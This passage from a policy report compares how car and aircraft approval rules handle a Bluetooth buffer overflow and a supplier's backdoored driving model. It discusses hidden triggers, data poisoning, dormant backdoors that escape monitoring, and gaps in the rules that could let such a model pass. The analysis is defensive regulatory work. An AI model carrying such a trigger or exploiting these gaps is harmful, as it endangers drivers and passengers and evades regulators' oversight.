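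The assessment has to cover every threat in an annex to the regulation. These threats include software bugs, such as buffer overflows, and hardware or software "engineered to enable an attack", a description that fits a backdoored model. The annex uses the word "backdoors" only for a way into a company's servers. It calls for good development practice against both threats, but for "cybersecurity testing with adequate coverage" only against bugs. A general duty to test the car's protections still applies to parts engineered for an attack.

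Suppliers can't obtain this approval themselves. The Vehicle Certification Agency, the British approval authority, explains in *Cyber Security and Software Updating* that manufacturers must identify supply-chain risks and pass security requirements on to the suppliers concerned.

Regulation 156 covers software updates after approval. The manufacturer must protect updates from tampering, keep a record of the software in each vehicle type, and check whether an update affects anything the authority approved. If it does, the manufacturer may need a new or extended approval.

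The two ISO documents give engineers more detail. ISO/SAE 21434 describes how to analyse threats, divide security work between a carmaker and its suppliers, and handle vulnerabilities. It recommends tests such as fuzzing, which helps against buffer overflows, but no equivalent for hidden triggers. Regulation 155 mentions the standard only in a footnote, as an example of what an authority's assessors should know. ISO/PAS 8800 covers errors in AI systems, including those caused by poor training data. It is mainly about accidental failures, though a careful check of the data could also uncover poisoning.

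The United States has no comparable approval before sale. Carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the government's cybersecurity guidance for them is voluntary. The connected-vehicle rule, which the Commerce Department adopted in January 2025, restricts software by origin, barring connectivity and automated-driving software from companies with close ties to China or Russia. The automated-driving part covers only systems that don't need the driver to watch the road constantly, so it excludes most of today's driver assistance.

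### How an aircraft gets approval

Aviation authorities also approve each design, but they examine the evidence more closely. The EU's aviation regulator, EASA, wrote cybersecurity into its certification standards in 2020. The FAA still adds special conditions to individual projects, as it did for the Boeing 787. It issued 68 sets of cybersecurity conditions from 2013 through 2022, each taking its staff about 170 hours on average, according to its *Equipment, Systems, and Network Information Security Protection* (2024).

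That document proposes a general rule for airliners, their engines and their propellers. EASA's standards also cover small aeroplanes and helicopters, for which the FAA considers its existing rules sufficient. The proposal has moved slowly. Chemical Facility Security News' *Aircraft Cybersecurity Special Conditions* (2026) noted on 1 June 2026 that the FAA had not yet sent a final version to the White House budget office. *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026), by Congress's audit office, the GAO, still described the rule as a proposal in July.

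The FAA continues to issue special conditions. The Federal Register's *Special Conditions* (2026) covers the Boeing 757-200, which Honeywell wants to connect to outside networks. It requires Honeywell to protect the aircraft's systems from unauthorised outside access, identify and counter other electronic threats, and give the airline procedures for keeping the protections working.

The conditions are short because other documents contain the technical detail. The applicant proposes a way to prove compliance, usually based on industry standards. DO-326A covers the security process, DO-356A the methods of analysis, and DO-355A keeping an aircraft secure in service. According to GAO, the applicant then submits design data and a risk assessment, and tests the protections on a prototype. The FAA approves the test plans and reviews the results.

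Part-IS regulates organisations rather than designs. Companies that design or build aircraft had to comply with its first part by 16 October 2025, according to EASA's *FAQ n.139292*. Airlines, maintenance companies and air traffic service providers followed on 22 February 2026 (Papageorgiou, 2026, *Part-IS is now fully applicable*). Accounts differ on how strict the second date is. The law firm Jones Day (2026) says EASA's guidance gives organisations another 18 months to reach full compliance, which would be August 2027. OPSGROUP, which advises aircraft operators, says there is no grace period and that inspectors will usually check at the next audit.

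Rules for drones are less settled. A proposed US rule would require manufacturers to protect drones' equipment and networks from unauthorised electronic interference, according to Crowell & Moring's *Hacker No Fly Zone*.

No authority has a finished general procedure for approving machine learning in aircraft. Conventional certification requires engineers to trace software back to written requirements, which they can't do for individual weights. EASA published guidance in 2024 for systems that assist people or work alongside them, and proposed its first rules on trustworthy AI in November 2025. In the guidance, EASA asks applicants to look for security risks specific to machine learning. This comes closer to covering backdoors than any of the binding aviation rules above, but a company can't yet get an aircraft approved just by following the guidance.

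### A buffer overflow in the infotainment system

Suppose the Bluetooth software in a car's infotainment system has a buffer overflow, as in the PerfektBlue attack. Regulation 155 makes the carmaker responsible for looking for this flaw, even if a supplier wrote the software. The required evidence is the risk assessment and the test results. The approval authority may never test the Bluetooth software, particularly if the carmaker rated the risk as low.

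The carmaker must keep looking for vulnerabilities after the car is on the road and fix the serious ones "within a reasonable timeframe", which the regulation does not define in days. It must also report to the authority at least once a year, or more often "if relevant". Other laws are stricter about dangerous flaws. EU vehicle law requires a carmaker to report a serious risk immediately, and US law requires a report within five working days after the carmaker decides that a defect affects safety. An overflow that exposes only the driver's phone book might not count as a serious risk or a safety defect.

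A carmaker that can update its cars over the internet could send out a finished patch within days. If the patch changes how the car type is protected, the carmaker must notify the authority, which can accept the change or ask for more tests. Getting a patch through the supply chain can take much longer. The supplier of the Bluetooth software with the PerfektBlue flaws sent out patches in September 2024, but some carmakers still had not passed them on to drivers when the flaws became public in July 2025.

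Regulation 155 calls for monitoring to continue after a car's production ends, but GlobalAutoRegs lists a request to the UN working group to clarify the legal basis for such duties and which authority they address. If nobody can enforce them, a car that lasts 15 years may go much of that time without anyone being obliged to patch it.

In an airliner, the same overflow might be in the seat-back entertainment system. The FAA's proposed rule covers only flaws that could affect the safety of the aircraft. It leaves equipment such as cabin card readers to other laws, unless an attacker could use it to reach safety systems. The applicant must therefore examine the entertainment system's connections, but can meet the rule by proving that the avionics are isolated, without removing every overflow from the seat-back software. The dispute over the 787 was about this kind of evidence, since Boeing relied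 on the aircraft's other defences.

The regulation adopted by the EU (2023) requires an airline's contractor that finds the flaw to tell the airline if it could affect flight safety. The airline must report a significant safety risk to its authority within 72 hours, and to the holder of the design approval if the flaw is in the aircraft. It must then deal with unacceptable risks "in a timely manner", which is as vague as the wording for cars. In the US, if an aircraft's special conditions require the airline to take security measures, the aircraft must also have a network security programme, which includes incident reporting.

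Fixing the aircraft usually takes longer, because changing approved software means changing the approved design. In January 2025, for example, Canada's aviation authority ordered a correction concerning access to the onboard network of some Bombardier business jets. The FAA adopted its own final rule on 17 February 2026, according to the National Law Review's *The Federal Aviation Administration Adopts New Airworthiness Directive for Bombardier Inc. Airplanes* (2026). Owners have six months from 4 March 2026 to fit locks to the network ports, according to PolicyRisk's *FAA Orders Airplane Wi-Fi Locks to Foil Sky-High Hackers* (2026).

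The American deadline for the lock came almost 20 months after the Canadian order. The aircraft were not necessarily exposed all that time, because the FAA had sent owners and operators an earlier directive. Authorities can also act much faster in an emergency by restricting or grounding an aircraft. But the example suggests a permanent fix can take more than a year even when everyone agrees on what it is.

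### A backdoored model from a supplier

If a carmaker buys a driving model with a hidden trigger, it again has to manage the risk, because Regulation 155 covers both suppliers and software engineered to enable an attack. The regulation is much less clear about what the carmaker has to show. The authority checks that the carmaker has collected and verified information from its supply chain, but the regulation doesn't explicitly require anyone to examine the weights, trace the training data or run a backdoor scanner. A carmaker might satisfy an assessor with contracts, a supplier's assurances and ordinary driving tests, which a backdoored model would pass.

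The annex also lists software manipulated before an update, "although the update process is intact". This describes a poisoned model in a genuine update almost exactly. The required protection is a secure update procedure, but that would deliver the poisoned model unchanged.

The reporting duties depend on somebody knowing about the backdoor. A dormant backdoor produces no unusual data for the carmaker's monitoring to detect. If a scanner raises an alarm, it may be false, and the regulation doesn't specify how sure the carmaker must be before telling the authority.

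Once the carmaker is sure, it can probably switch the feature off quite quickly by remote update. Replacing the model takes longer because engineers have to find a clean version, adapt it and repeat the safety tests. A new driving model is much more likely than a Bluetooth patch to change something the authority approved, so the carmaker may need another approval under Regulation 156.

The US connected-vehicle rule would help only if the model's supplier had prohibited ties and the model was part of a covered system. It wouldn't stop an employee of an American supplier from planting a trigger, or an outsider from poisoning public text that the supplier used for training.

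A backdoored model fits the aircraft rules even less well. The FAA's proposal concerns harm from unauthorised access or changes to information and aircraft systems. It includes malware and lists software that airlines load onto aircraft as a possible source of vulnerabilities, so an assessor could count a backdoored model as a threat. But if the manufacturer installs the model through its normal process, nobody has gained unauthorised access to the aircraft. The first of the conditions for the 757, which covers access from outside, would not apply, and the assessor would have to rely on the broader duty to identify electronic threats.

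The aircraft manufacturer would have to look for the backdoor as part of its security assessment, and Part-IS would require it to consider the supplier too. Part-IS also requires organisations to detect departures from normal performance, which a dormant backdoor doesn't cause. If someone found the backdoor and it posed a significant risk to flight safety, it would have to be reported within 72 hours. The airline could stop using the function at once, but a replacement model would need approval as a design change. Nobody can say how long that would take, because the procedure for approving such models isn't finished. It might be easier to certify a simple runtime monitor around the model than to prove that the model's weights contain no trigger.

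Other laws explicitly address this threat. The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires makers of high-risk AI systems to take measures against data poisoning and the poisoning of pre-trained models. But it largely exempts cars and aircraft because they have their own approval laws. The European Commission must take the AI Act's requirements into account when it writes further rules under those laws. The US defence authorisation act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to draw up security requirements for AI suppliers that address data poisoning and tampering. A carmaker that sells the same model to civilian customers has no such explicit duty.

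### General duties or specific tests

The best argument for general duties is that the rules change slowly. The FAA set its first conditions for the 787 in 2008. A working group of industry and government experts recommended a general rule in 2016, and the FAA proposed one in 2024 that was still not final two years later. If that proposal had prescribed a test for backdoors, the test would have predated Lazarus and might not detect it. Manufacturers can adopt a new detector under a general duty without waiting for a new law.

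A general rule also lets each company choose the evidence that suits its design. The FAA's draft guidance describes an acceptable way to comply, "but not the only means". This flexibility is useful for AI because no detector suits every kind of model. A mandatory scan could make matters worse if attackers designed their backdoors to pass it and carmakers treated a pass as proof of safety.

The argument for specific tests is that general duties let the regulated company decide too much. The carmaker assesses its own risks, and that assessment guides what the authority tests. If neither of them thinks of poisoned weights, neither will look for them. Authorities can also interpret "adequate coverage" and "reasonable timeframe" differently. The countries that wrote Regulation 155 evidently saw this problem, because they require authorities to share their assessment methods and the minimum performance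 they accept.

Specific tests would make manufacturers' claims easier to compare. For example, an authority could plant backdoors in copies of a carmaker's model and measure how many the carmaker's inspection finds. This would test the inspection without requiring a particular detector. The authority could also require a record of where each set of weights came from and who changed it. The record wouldn't reveal a trigger, but investigators could use it to find other cars with the same model.

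Regulators could also name the threat without specifying how to test for it. Carmakers already have to consider every threat in the annex to Regulation 155, so adding poisoned data and altered weights to the annex would make them address both. There is little sign of such a change. The early 2026 amendment proposals listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 155* concern converted vehicles and vehicles built in several stages.
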